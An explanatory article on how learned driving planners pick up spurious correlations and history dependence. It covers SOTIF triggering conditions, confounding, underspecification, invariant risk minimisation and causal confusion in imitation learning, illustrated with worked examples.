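# Unknown triggering conditions and spurious correlations in learned driving functions

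## Triggering conditions and learned driving functions

A learned driving function is a part of an automated driving system whose behaviour comes from training on data. Cameras and other sensors record many hours of traffic, and an optimisation procedure adjusts a neural network until its outputs are close to the correct ones. The procedure uses any pattern in the recordings that improves the match, including some that have nothing to do with driving. The function can therefore work well for a long time and then act unsafely in a situation that nobody had listed as dangerous, even though no sensor, chip or line of code is broken. Safety engineers call the circumstance that sets off such behaviour a triggering condition.

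Suppose a company trains a planner, the part of the system that chooses path and speed, on recordings of human driving in one city. Most junctions there have a grey steel cabinet that holds the traffic light controls, so drivers who braked for a junction often did so near a cabinet. The trained planner brakes for junctions as it should, but partly because of the cabinets. When the vehicle passes a telephone company's similar cabinet on a straight road with no junction nearby, it brakes hard and risks a collision with a van close behind.

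### From trigger to harm

The usual vocabulary for analysing such a case comes from ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022). SOTIF means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a weakness in a system's specification or performance that can contribute to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it. *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF* (Ahlbrecht, Salem and colleagues, 2025) quotes the standard's definition of a triggering condition as a "specific condition of a scenario that serves as an initiator" of the system's reaction. A triggering condition is unknown if nobody identified it before release.

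In the example, the triggering condition is a cabinet in the camera image on an open road. It activates a functional insufficiency, the planner's dependence on cabinets. This leads to an output insufficiency, ISO's term for the deficient output of a single element of the system. Here, the planner issues a speed profile with a deceleration of, say, 5 metres per second squared when no deceleration is needed. The brakes carry out this profile, and the needless braking of the whole vehicle is the hazardous behaviour.

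Harm also requires someone close behind who cannot avoid the collision. A van following one second behind at 50 km/h will hit the car if the car brakes to a standstill and the van driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes equally hard. On an empty road, the same plan would do little more than jolt the passengers.

A step in this chain does not always lead to the next. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that encounters a stop sign of a design absent from its training data. If the network mistakes it for another sign that also requires a stop, the output is wrong but the vehicle still stops. The paper also adds a step at the start of the chain, the source of the insufficiency, which it calls a safety concern. In the example, this is the lack of similar signs in the training data. The addition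 is useful because the same wrong output can have different sources. Braking for a cabinet and braking for a reflection in a shop window may produce identical brake-pedal logs but need different repairs.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, point out that a momentary error is usually harmless and that harm comes from a pattern of errors over time. Braking at 5 m/s² for a tenth of a second slows a vehicle by less than 2 km/h, while braking at that rate for two seconds slows it by 36 km/h. They therefore specify hazardous errors as patterns, such as the total time a detector misses an obstacle as the vehicle approaches it.

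The CCAM Taxonomy's *Triggering condition* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated mobility, describes a case similar to the cabinet, in which an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The perception output contains a vehicle that does not exist, so an engineer who compares the log with the video will find the error. The cabinet case need not involve a false detection. Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that planning has no ground truth, and one can judge a plan only by its quality or by its distance from a desired policy.

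It is also debatable which kind of insufficiency the cabinet exposes. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) follows the standard in separating insufficiencies of specification, where a possibly incomplete specification contributes to the hazard, from performance insufficiencies, where a technical limit does. A dependence on cabinets looks like a technical limit of the trained network. But the recordings largely take the place of a written specification, and they left open whether the junction or the cabinet was the reason to brake, so calling the dependence an insufficiency of specification also seems defensible.

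### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous for the system and whether the developers know about them. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) numbers the four categories: Area 1 is known and not hazardous, Area 2 is known and hazardous, Area 3 is unknown and hazardous, and Area 4 is unknown and not hazardous. The drive past the telephone cabinet starts in Area 3. It moves to Area 2 when somebody discovers the problem, and to Area 1 after a successful repair.

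*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the standard's method as shrinking the unknown hazardous category until no unreasonable risk remains. Czarnecki and Kuwajima lay out the activities clause by clause. Developers first identify hazards and set acceptance criteria, then look for the insufficiencies and triggering conditions that could cause those hazards. They test the known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and keep watching for new problems once the vehicles are in use. If the risk is too high, they change the system and repeat the process. The residual risk is the risk that remains after all these measures, including the risk from situations nobody has thought of.

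*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* states the goal as fewer hazardous scenarios, while Patel and colleagues state it as less risk from them. The difference matters because a single scenario that occurs every day can add more risk than a thousand that each occur once in a decade, so a falling count alone is weak evidence that risk has fallen. One of ISO's examples of an acceptance criterion is a rate of one accident per given number of kilometres.

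Which area a scenario belongs to also depends on how finely one describes it. Every driving system has an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and times of day its makers designed it for. Abrecht and colleagues argue that nobody can specify an ODD in full detail. One can list the signs, lanes and road users at an intersection, but colours, textures and lighting make the number of combinations practically infinite. A test catalogue might contain the entry "straight urban road, dry, daylight, light traffic" and list many successful runs under it. The drive past the cabinet also fits that description, so an Area 3 scenario can fall under an entry that the catalogue records as Area 1.

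### What each standard covers

ISO 21448 complements the older ISO 26262 series, which does not cover this kind of accident. ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, meaning hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed sensor or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazardous event by severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily the people involved can still avert harm), and the three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calls the standard fault-oriented and notes that it requires evidence down to the verification of single software units.

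None of this covers the cabinet case, because the camera delivers a correct image, the processor multiplies correctly, and the network's weights are exactly the ones that training produced. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but treats them separately because ISO 26262 deals with departures from an intended functionality that is assumed to be safe, whereas here the function itself is the problem.

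*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a fault analysis and an ISO 21448 analysis reach different conclusions. A driver-assistance feature lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways while they remain responsible for the driving. The system mistakes a similar road alongside the motorway for the motorway itself and offers the feature there. The fault analysis rates this event as severe but infrequent and normally controllable, so it assigns no integrity level. ISO 21448 requires an assessment of the residual risk whenever severity and controllability are both above the lowest class, as they are here. A component can therefore have no special safety requirements under the fault analysis and still need a full examination under ISO 21448.

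The third document is ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), which covers vehicle systems that contain artificial intelligence, mainly machine learning. It tailors and extends the two older standards, which still cover hazard analysis. It adds a causal model of the errors peculiar to AI systems, a method for deriving safety requirements for such systems, and guidance on their data, testing and monitoring in operation. The guidance on data is the most relevant to the case of the cabinet, since analyzing the dataset is a natural time to ask what else was in the picture when the drivers braked. ISO considers detailed requirements impossible because applications vary so much and the technology changes so fast, so it concentrates on principles for a safety argument specific to each project.

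The applicable documents depend on the function. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, assess a neural network that estimates a battery's charge, for which ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 suffice. A function that uses cameras, radar or lidar also needs ISO 21448. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) raises a more serious difficulty. ISO/PAS 8800 presupposes that the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle has already been broken down into error rates for the AI component, but nobody has done this for Level 3 systems, which drive without constant supervision but can call on the driver to take over. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026 and had a working draft of a second edition of ISO 21448 by July.

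### How a driving function learns

Czarnecki and Kuwajima list perception, prediction, planning and control as the typical functions of a driving system. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as the position of each vehicle and pedestrian. Prediction estimates what those road users may do next, and can fail by omitting a plausible future, such as an oncoming car turning. Planning chooses the vehicle's own path and speed, and control turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Developers can train any of these functions separately and write the rest by hand, or train a single network, called an end-to-end planner, to turn sensor data directly into a planned path.

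The choice affects how an irrelevant object can cause braking. If engineers wrote the planner by hand, a cabinet causes braking only when perception reports something that the planner's rules require it to brake for. In an end-to-end planner, any pixel can influence the plan without passing through such rules. Separate modules can still learn spurious correlations. For example, a trained detector may come to recognise pedestrians partly by the pavement they usually stand on.

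The commonest way to train a planner is imitation learning, in which the planner learns to reproduce the recorded actions of an expert, either a human or a scripted driver with privileged information in a simulator. Each training example pairs an input $x_t$, such as the camera images at time $t$, with the expert's action $a_t$, often given as the path the expert drove over the next few seconds. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the average error

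$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_t),\,a_t\big),$$

where $f_\theta(x_t)$ is the planner's output and $\ell$ measures how far it lies from the expert's action, for example as the squared distance between the two paths. The expert's reasons appear nowhere in this formula. In the example, the junction is a confounder, a common cause of both the cabinet and the braking, and the planner can lower its error by responding to either.

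One of the two ways developers score a planner is open-loop evaluation, in which they feed it a recorded drive and compare its plan at each moment with what the recorded driver did. The planner's choices don't affect the recording, so if it plans to brake when the driver did not, the next image still comes from a car that did not brake. This method is cheap and repeatable, and it uses real sensor data. However, it penalises good plans that differ from the driver's, and it barely penalises small steering errors that would carry the vehicle a little further from the lane centre at every step on a real road.

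In closed-loop evaluation the planner drives, usually in a simulator and sometimes on a track or a road. Its output moves the vehicle, which changes the next input. Errors can therefore build on one another, much as they do in traffic. However, a simulator has to produce believable images and believable reactions from other road users, and a planner may fail because of a flaw in the simulation. Neither open-loop nor closed-loop evaluation reveals the planner's dependence on cabinets unless the test contains a cabinet away from a junction. If the test recordings come from the same city as the training recordings, this dependence may even improve the open-loop score.

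### Functions with memory

So far the planner's output has depended on the present input alone. Many planners need more than that. A single image does not show how fast another car is moving, and a pedestrian who has just walked behind a parked van is no longer in the image at all. A function with memory therefore has a second input, its stored state $s_t$, which it updates at every step:

$$y_t = f(x_t, s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = g(x_t, s_t).$$

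Here $y_t$ is the output at time $t$, and $g$ is the rule that computes the next stored state from the current input and stored state. In a recurrent neural network, the stored state is a set of numbers that the network passes from one time step to the next. In other designs it is a buffer of the last few images, a list of tracked objects or the previous plan. Because $s_t$ is computed from $x_{t-1}$ and $s_{t-1}$, and $s_{t-1}$ from earlier inputs, the output can depend on the whole input sequence since the system started, a property called history dependence.

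If a driving function has memory, a bench test that shows it one image at a time and resets the memory in between examines $f(x, s_0)$ for only a single initial state $s_0$. The same image may produce a different plan depending on the images that came before it, and the number of possible sequences is very large. A planner that receives ten images a second and keeps three seconds of them holds thirty images. Even if each image could differ from the standard case in only one yes-or-no respect, there would be more than a billion possible sequences.

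A planner with no memory can still be influenced by its own past actions, because its inputs often include ego status (the vehicle's speed, acceleration and steering state). In closed loop, these values result from what the planner did a moment ago. After braking, it receives a lower speed as its next input. If the recorded drivers usually kept slowing down once they had started, the planner may respond to the lower speed by braking more.

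### Three sorts of trigger

Triggering conditions for a learned driving function differ in how they relate to the driving task. Some are relevant to the task and make driving difficult for anyone, such as glare that washes out the camera image. Ahlbrecht and colleagues give another example, in which snow covers a kerbstone, the system's perception of the lanes is too weak to cope, and the vehicle drives over the kerb towards people at a bus stop. An engineer who knows roads and sensors can list many of these conditions before the first test drive.

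Czarnecki and Kuwajima's classification shows why irrelevant features such as the cabinet escape attention. They classify conditions by whether they affect the step from hazardous behaviour to harm and whether they affect the system's input. An obstacle ahead affects both, road friction affects the harm but not the camera image, and the obstacle's colour, like the cabinet, affects only the image. They note that every triggering condition affects the input, but not every condition that affects the input is a triggering condition. Their hazard analysis models only conditions that bear on harm, so it leaves out the cabinet. The later search for causes has to include it, because the candidates at that stage are everything a camera can record.

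A trigger can also be a particular sequence of past inputs. Two identical vehicles at the same spot on a clear road, with the same current image and speed, can behave differently if their past inputs differ. Suppose one has been travelling steadily, while the other has just slowed for a cyclist who has since turned off. The second vehicle may keep braking because its planner's stored state still reflects the slowing. Different kinds of trigger can also combine, since a cabinet that left the image two seconds ago may still be represented in the stored state.

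ISO 21448, as quoted by Ahlbrecht and colleagues, defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes over time, so a triggering condition can be a history of scenes. Work on learned functions has not always considered such triggers. Abrecht and colleagues restrict their catalogue to perception without feedback loops and to networks without recurrence, which excludes stored state. Czarnecki and Kuwajima do consider time, but mainly by asking which patterns of output error are dangerous. Finding the input patterns that produce those errors is a separate problem, and it can be the harder one for a function with memory.

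Analysing the driving task would not identify a grey cabinet, or the way a vehicle happened to approach a stretch of empty road, as a trigger. Finding such a trigger requires examining the training data, the trained function or the vehicle's behaviour.

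## Why training can make irrelevant features matter

An imitating planner can lower its training error by using any feature that predicts the recorded action, whether or not that feature caused the action. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes machines as "recklessly absorbing all the correlations found in training data". It calls a correlation spurious if we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Moving a driving function to another city can break such a correlation, because the cabinets may stand in different places there while drivers still brake for pedestrians.

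### A common cause of the scene and the action

In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which audits end-to-end planners, and *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which retrains them, use the same basic causal graph for driving. Its variables are the context C, what the planner perceives S, and the action Y. The context includes road layout, weather, traffic density and the habits of whoever collected the data. Arrows run from C to S, from C to Y, and from S to Y.

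A planner should learn the arrow from S to Y, as when a pedestrian steps out and the driver brakes. But the two arrows that leave C also connect S with Y, forming a backdoor path. Tang and colleagues suppose that other cars in the training data brake mostly at intersections. A planner trained on such data may learn to slow down for the intersections themselves. It would then slow down needlessly at an empty intersection, and it might also react sluggishly to a car that brakes somewhere else, which is probably more dangerous.

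Two probabilities keep these connections apart. $P(Y \mid S)$ is the probability of action Y among the recorded frames in which S happened to be present. $P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(S))$ is the probability of Y if somebody put S there by hand and left everything else alone. Splitting each by context gives

$$P(Y \mid S) = \sum_c P(Y \mid S, c)\,P(c \mid S),$$

$$P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(S)) = \sum_c P(Y \mid S, c)\,P(c).$$

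The second line is the adjustment formula, which differs from the first only in how it weights each context. The first formula weights each context by how common it is among frames with flower beds, because seeing a flower bed is evidence about where the car is. The second uses each context's overall frequency, because planting a flower bed doesn't change where the car is.

The formula gives the right answer only if C includes every common cause of S and Y. It also needs recordings with and without S in every context, since otherwise there are no data to estimate some $P(Y \mid S, c)$. Tang and colleagues point out that the context in driving data is high-dimensional and that nobody has recorded it as a variable, so they have to approximate it.

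### Flower beds and braking

Suppose that 20% of the recorded frames show a town centre and 80% show an open road. Flower beds appear in 90% of the town-centre frames and 5% of the open-road frames. The expert brakes in 50% of the town-centre frames and 2% of the open-road frames, and ignores flower beds. In 10,000 frames, the counts are as follows.

| Context | Flower bed | Frames | Frames with braking |
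|---|---|---|---|
| Town centre | yes | 1,800 | 900 |
| Town centre | no | 200 | 100 |
| Open road | yes | 400 | 8 |
| Open road | no | 7,600 | 152 |

There are 2,200 frames with a flower bed, and the expert brakes in 908 of them, so

$$P(\text{brake} \mid \text{bed}) = \frac{900 + 8}{1{,}800 + 400} \approx 41\%.$$

Among the 7,800 frames without one, the expert brakes in 252:

$$P(\text{brake} \mid \text{no bed}) = \frac{100 + 152}{200 + 7{,}600} \approx 3\%.$$

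For the intervention, the adjustment formula takes the braking rate in each context and weights it by how common that context is overall:

$$P(\text{brake} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{bed})) = 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.02 \times 0.8 = 11.6\%.$$

The calculation for removing all flower beds is identical, because the braking rate within each context is the same with or without them. It also gives 11.6%. A gap of 38 percentage points in the recordings therefore corresponds to no causal effect at all. (The 11.6% is not a target. A planner that braked in a random 11.6% of frames would be a menace.)

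Yet using the flower beds lowers the error. A very simple planner might output only a probability of braking and be scored by the squared difference from what the expert did. If it always outputs the overall braking rate of 11.6%, its average error is about 0.103. If it outputs 41% when it detects a flower bed and 3% otherwise, the error falls by about 24%, to about 0.078.

A real planner, which sees the whole image, can ignore the flowers without making its predictions worse only if it recognises the town centre perfectly. Suppose it infers the context from the buildings and is right in 90% of town-centre frames and 90% of other frames, whether or not there is a flower bed. When the buildings suggest a town centre, the expert brakes in 49% of the frames with a flower bed and 11% of those without. The best possible prediction from these two inputs still depends heavily on the flowers, because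 they help correct the planner's mistakes in judging the context from the buildings.

### Shortcuts

A network may rely on a feature like this even when it does not need to. Researchers call a rule that works on the training data for the wrong reasons a shortcut. The 2023 paper *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* lists several hypotheses about why networks use shortcuts. According to the paper, the most common is that the relevant features only partly predict the answer, as in the calculation above. Another is that networks favour simple features over complicated ones that predict better. For example, an image network can probably pick out a patch of bright petals more easily than the arrangement of kerbs, shopfronts and signs that makes a street a town centre.

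The proportions in the data matter too. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) hypothesises that a network quickly learns a simple pattern that fits most of the examples and then memorises the exceptions. In his example, a classifier is trained on many cows on grass and camels on sand, with a few of each in the other setting. It reaches zero training error but misclassifies every new image of a cow on a beach, because it has learned to sort by background and memorised the few training images that did not fit.

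If planners behave this way, a few counterexamples in the training data give little protection. The flower-bed recordings contain 392 open-road frames in which the expert passed a flower bed without braking. A large network could memorise those frames by their incidental details and still brake for flower beds on open roads outside the training data.

### Why held-out data do not reveal the error

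Developers normally train a network on part of their recordings and measure its error on the rest. This catches a network that has only memorised its training examples, but not a planner that relies on flower beds, because flower beds and braking are correlated in the held-out frames too. The planner that uses flower beds also has a 24% lower error on those frames, so a developer who chose between the two versions by this score would wrongly pick that one.

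In a second city with the same traffic, flower beds are equally common in town centres and on open roads. The result reverses there, and the planner that uses flower beds has an error of about 0.127, 24% higher than if it had ignored them.

The way developers divide recordings into training and test data can hide a planner's dependence on flower beds. Abrecht and colleagues warn that nearly identical images from one sequence may end up in both sets, and that recordings from particular areas of a city may not be independent of each other. They mention the street-scene dataset Cityscapes, which assigns each city to only one part of the data. This split can reveal the planner's dependence if the cities plant flower beds in different places.

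D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) examined another weakness of held-out scores in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. If every recorded town centre had flower beds and no recorded open road did, a planner that responded to flowers would have the same error on every frame as one that responded to buildings. Which one training produced could depend on chance.

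D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the best-scoring model has to use the spurious feature. In one of their examples, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have rested on information missing from the image, so a network that ignored them would have scored worse. The planner with the 90% reading of the buildings is in the same position. When a failure comes from underspecification, a sound model with an equally good score exists, but the developer can't use the score to select it.

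To find out how much chance can affect the result of training, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. On ordinary test images the copies had almost the same accuracy, with an average of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Two copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary test images, but on 51% of a set showing everyday objects in unusual settings and positions.

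These figures show that the copies behaved differently, but not which features they used. An experiment with language models in the same paper gives more evidence about the features. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a model that rates how similar two sentences are, and measured how strongly each version associated professions with men or women. The correlation between a version's associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while scores on the task stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. Some versions therefore relied on gender associations as a shortcut much more than others with similar scores.

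None of these models drove a car, and all are several years old, but the argument does not depend on the task. Abrecht and colleagues apply it to ISO 21448, writing that two networks with the same performance may have completely different functional insufficiencies. A company that retrains its planner therefore cannot assume that the old list of triggering conditions still applies, even if only the seed changed and the test score stayed the same.

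### Local and global spurious correlations

The flower-bed planner's flaw became visible in the second city because the correlation was different there. Guo and colleagues call spurious correlations local if they change between environments, and global if they hold in every environment in the data. An environment can be a city, a season, a camera model or any other grouping of the recordings.

Arjovsky and colleagues built a training method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), on this difference. They observe that developers usually pool their data and shuffle them, which destroys the information about what changes between sources. IRM keeps the environments separate. It splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which extracts features from the input, and a final rule $w$, which turns those features into an output. With $R^e$ as the average error in environment $e$, the method solves

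$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

The condition on the right requires one final rule to be the best in every environment. Suppose that $\Phi$ extracts only whether there is a flower bed. In the first city, the best rule is to predict braking with 41% probability if there is a flower bed and 3% otherwise. In the second, the best rule is to predict 11.6% whether or not there is one. No rule is best in both cities, so the method rejects this representation. If $\Phi$ instead extracts whether the street is a town centre, the best rule in both cities is to predict 50% for a town centre and 2% otherwise, so the representation satisfies the condition.

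The condition is too hard to compute directly for a neural network, so the practical version adds a penalty instead. The penalty grows with how much slightly rescaling the model's output in any one environment would change the error there.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimization (IRM) by training a model to classify images of handwritten digits as low or high. They deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images, so a model using only the digits' shapes could be right at most 75% of the time. They also coloured the digits so that colour agreed with the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments but 17.1% in the test environment, far below random guessing. IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. Because its training accuracy was almost 17 points lower,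 a developer who looked only at held-out data from the training environments would have rejected it.

IRM can detect a spurious correlation only if it varies between training environments. If the second city has the same mix of roads, and also has flower beds in 90% of town-centre frames and 5% of open-road frames, then 41% and 3% is the best rule there too, and the flower beds pass the test as easily as the buildings. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simple linear model that no amount of data is enough to identify the relevant features when the spurious relation is identical in all environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text, likewise treats variation between the training environments as a condition for IRM to succeed.

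Global spurious correlations are plausible. If signal cabinets follow a national standard, a planner's training data from one country may show them at signal-controlled junctions in every city, and the first counterexample may come from abroad. The effects of the driver's own past actions could also create such a correlation, since braking slows a car everywhere. Guo and colleagues conclude that data alone cannot distinguish a global spurious correlation from a cause, and they add outside knowledge about which objects could physically affect the car.

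Even a correlation that changes between cities can pass the test if it changes too little. If flower beds appeared in 85% of the second city's town-centre frames, the best rule there would be 40.9% and 3.8%, compared with 41.3% and 3.2% in the first city. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) shows that the practical penalty may accept spurious features when the training environments are very similar. IRM can also reject a relevant feature, because it assumes that the relation between causes and action stays the same. If drivers brake in 60% of town-centre frames in one city and 50% in the other, the relevant feature fails the test.

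The method has had modest success outside constructed examples. Lopez-Paz, one of its inventors, now writes that the evidence that it outperforms ordinary training "was limited". He attributes this partly to the difficult optimisation and partly to how little information a single label carries.

Zhou and colleagues trained classifiers to tell land birds from water birds in pictures where the background usually matched the bird. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each classifier handled worst. Ordinary training achieved 68% and IRM 74%, but ordinary training reached 84% when they removed the shared bias from the training data. At least on this task, changing the data helped more than changing the training method.

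### Whether more data cures the problem

One might object that these problems are specific to small datasets. A manufacturer with a large fleet records far more than one city, and its millions of hours of driving will include flower beds on open roads and cabinets away from junctions.

Arjovsky and colleagues grant that ordinary training can find the invariant rule if one rule is right in every environment and the data come from a great many environments. They also suggest that ordinary training works so well on many recognition tasks because people label an image using only what is in it, and the relation between image and label is much the same everywhere. By this argument, a pedestrian detector should benefit more reliably from additional data than a planner that imitates drivers.

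New recordings help only if they break the coincidence. If the company adds 2,000 open-road frames with flower beds, in which drivers brake at the usual rate of 2%, the braking rate among all frames with flower beds drops from 41% to 23%. If it records a hundred times as many frames on the original streets, the rate stays at 41% and the company just measures it more precisely. Zhou and colleagues prove a related result for their linear model. Under certain conditions, the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of how much the spurious relation varies between environments, so halving the variation quadruples the number needed.

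*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) reported that driving performance can get worse as training data increase, because most real driving consists of a few simple behaviours and the variety grows too slowly. Tang and colleagues reported that 75% of the scenes in nuScenes, a widely used public dataset, show straight driving. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) added the paths of other cars to the recorded driver's own and achieved competitive results with a tenth of the original dataset. This result supports variety over volume, but it does not measure what the planner relied on.

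When counterexamples are rare, their share of the training data matters. *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) mentions driving agents that stop at pedestrian crossings even when no pedestrian is there, because crossings and pedestrians so often appear together. In the paper's simulated experiment, an agent trained on images with a misleading yellow tile eventually reached the same solution as one trained without it, but needed four times as many training steps. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), some imitators with a misleading extra input caught up after many more demonstrations, while others never did.

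Some confounding remains however much one records. A driver may pull over outside a bakery because a passenger has asked for bread. The camera records an awning and an empty kerb, and nothing in the recording contains the request. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate hidden causes of this kind, which the expert knows about and the imitator does not, from disturbances that neither of them observes, such as gusts of wind. For the disturbances they derive the error exactly. If the recorded action $a_t$ is what the expert intended plus a disturbance $u_t$, then the best prediction of the action from the history $h_t$ is

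$$\mathbb{E}[a_t \mid h_t] = \pi(h_t) + \mathbb{E}[u_t \mid h_t],$$

where $\pi(h_t)$ is the best estimate of the intended action. A disturbance that lasts for several steps also affects the earlier states and actions in the history, so the last term is generally not zero. The imitator copies it along with the expert's intentions, and more recordings only make the copy more exact. Shao and colleagues can remove the term if disturbances far enough apart in time are independent, but they tested their method on ticket pricing and simulated robots, not on driving.

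Collecting the right counterexamples also requires someone to suspect the feature. A team that suspects flower beds can film some on open roads. For features nobody has thought of, Zhou and colleagues suggest checking how much each learned feature's correlation with the output varies across environments, and looking for more varied environments if most of these correlations hardly vary. But a feature whose correlation never varies could be a true cause or a coincidence that holds in every environment. To tell which, the team has to change the feature and judge whether the plan should change too.

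## Experiments on dependence on past inputs

A driver's previous action predicts the next one in every city, because people mostly keep doing what they were doing. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) trained planners on 100 hours of driving by a scripted expert in CARLA, a driving simulator. Steering and acceleration each ranged from −1 to 1. The squared change in the pair between consecutive time steps was below 0.001 in 69% of cases and at least 0.1 in only 9%.

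A planner that does not receive the previous action as an input can still infer it, because two successive images show how far the car has moved and a falling speed shows that it has been braking. The planner can then do well on recorded drives by continuing whatever the expert was doing. It will be wrong only when the expert did something new, and those moments are often the ones that matter for safety.

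The past also differs from flower beds and cabinets because, after training, the planner's own decisions become part of it. In the recordings, an expert chose the previous action for a reason, but in closed loop the planner chose it, so a mistake can prolong itself.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* introduced the idea with a thought experiment. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The first network can reach a low training error by braking whenever the light is on. But on the road, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so a pedestrian alone will not make the network stop. The second network has to learn to brake in response to pedestrians,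 so it drives better even though it receives less information.

In the paper's causal graph, the previous state and action influence everything in the current observation. The light is an effect of earlier braking, and a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. An intervention, such as switching the light on by hand, would expose the mistake because the expert would drive on as before.

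The researchers then built this situation into five simulated tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, which has a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task they trained two imitators with the same architecture and demonstrations. In MountainCar and Hopper, one imitator also received the expert's previous action as an extra number, and the other received random noise in its place. In the Atari games, one saw the previous action as a digit in the corner of the screen, and the other saw the ordinary screen.

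All the imitators reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations, but those that saw the previous action performed worse at the task itself. In Pong, the imitator that saw the previous action as a digit in the corner of the image predicted the expert's held-out moves better than the one without the digit, but played worse. The two versions differed only in this extra input, so it almost certainly caused the difference. It is less clear how far the result applies to driving, where the image seldom shows the previous action so directly.

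The paper reproduces driving results from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), by Wang and colleagues. They trained two planners with identical architectures on overhead views from the game Grand Theft Auto V. One planner also received its own car's recent path.

| Input | Held-out perplexity | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
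| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Perplexity measures how badly a planner predicts the expert's actions, so lower is better. The planner with history predicted better but covered only about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. The collision figures have a wide spread. The table shows the problem in a realistic setting, but Wang and colleagues did not investigate why history made the driving worse.

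### Searching for the causes by intervention

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* examined whether the misleading input could be identified from the recordings alone in MountainCar. Two of the imitator's three inputs were genuine causes of the expert's action, and the third, the previous action, was the misleading one. Each input carried between 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the expert's next action. Given the previous state and action, none carried more than 0.03 bits, and the misleading input carried the most. None of the three would have qualified as a cause under a standard statistical test.

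The test fails because the previous state and action fully determine the current state of this simulator. Once those are known, observing the current state adds no information, even if the expert reacts to it. The paper notes that at least part of the state is determined this way in many realistic tasks.

The researchers therefore turned to intervention. They gave each input variable a switch that could hide it from the network. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ settings of the switches, each representing a hypothesis about which variables the expert responds to. The researchers trained a single network to imitate the expert under randomly chosen settings, so that it could act under any of them. They then found the right setting in two ways.

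One method was to let the network act under different switch settings, record the total reward for each attempt, and fit a simple linear model to estimate which switches helped. On MountainCar and Hopper, this found the true causes within tens of attempts. The other method was to collect the situations in which the settings disagreed most, ask the expert what to do there, and keep the setting that agreed best with the expert's answers. This worked on the same two tasks but not on the Atari games.

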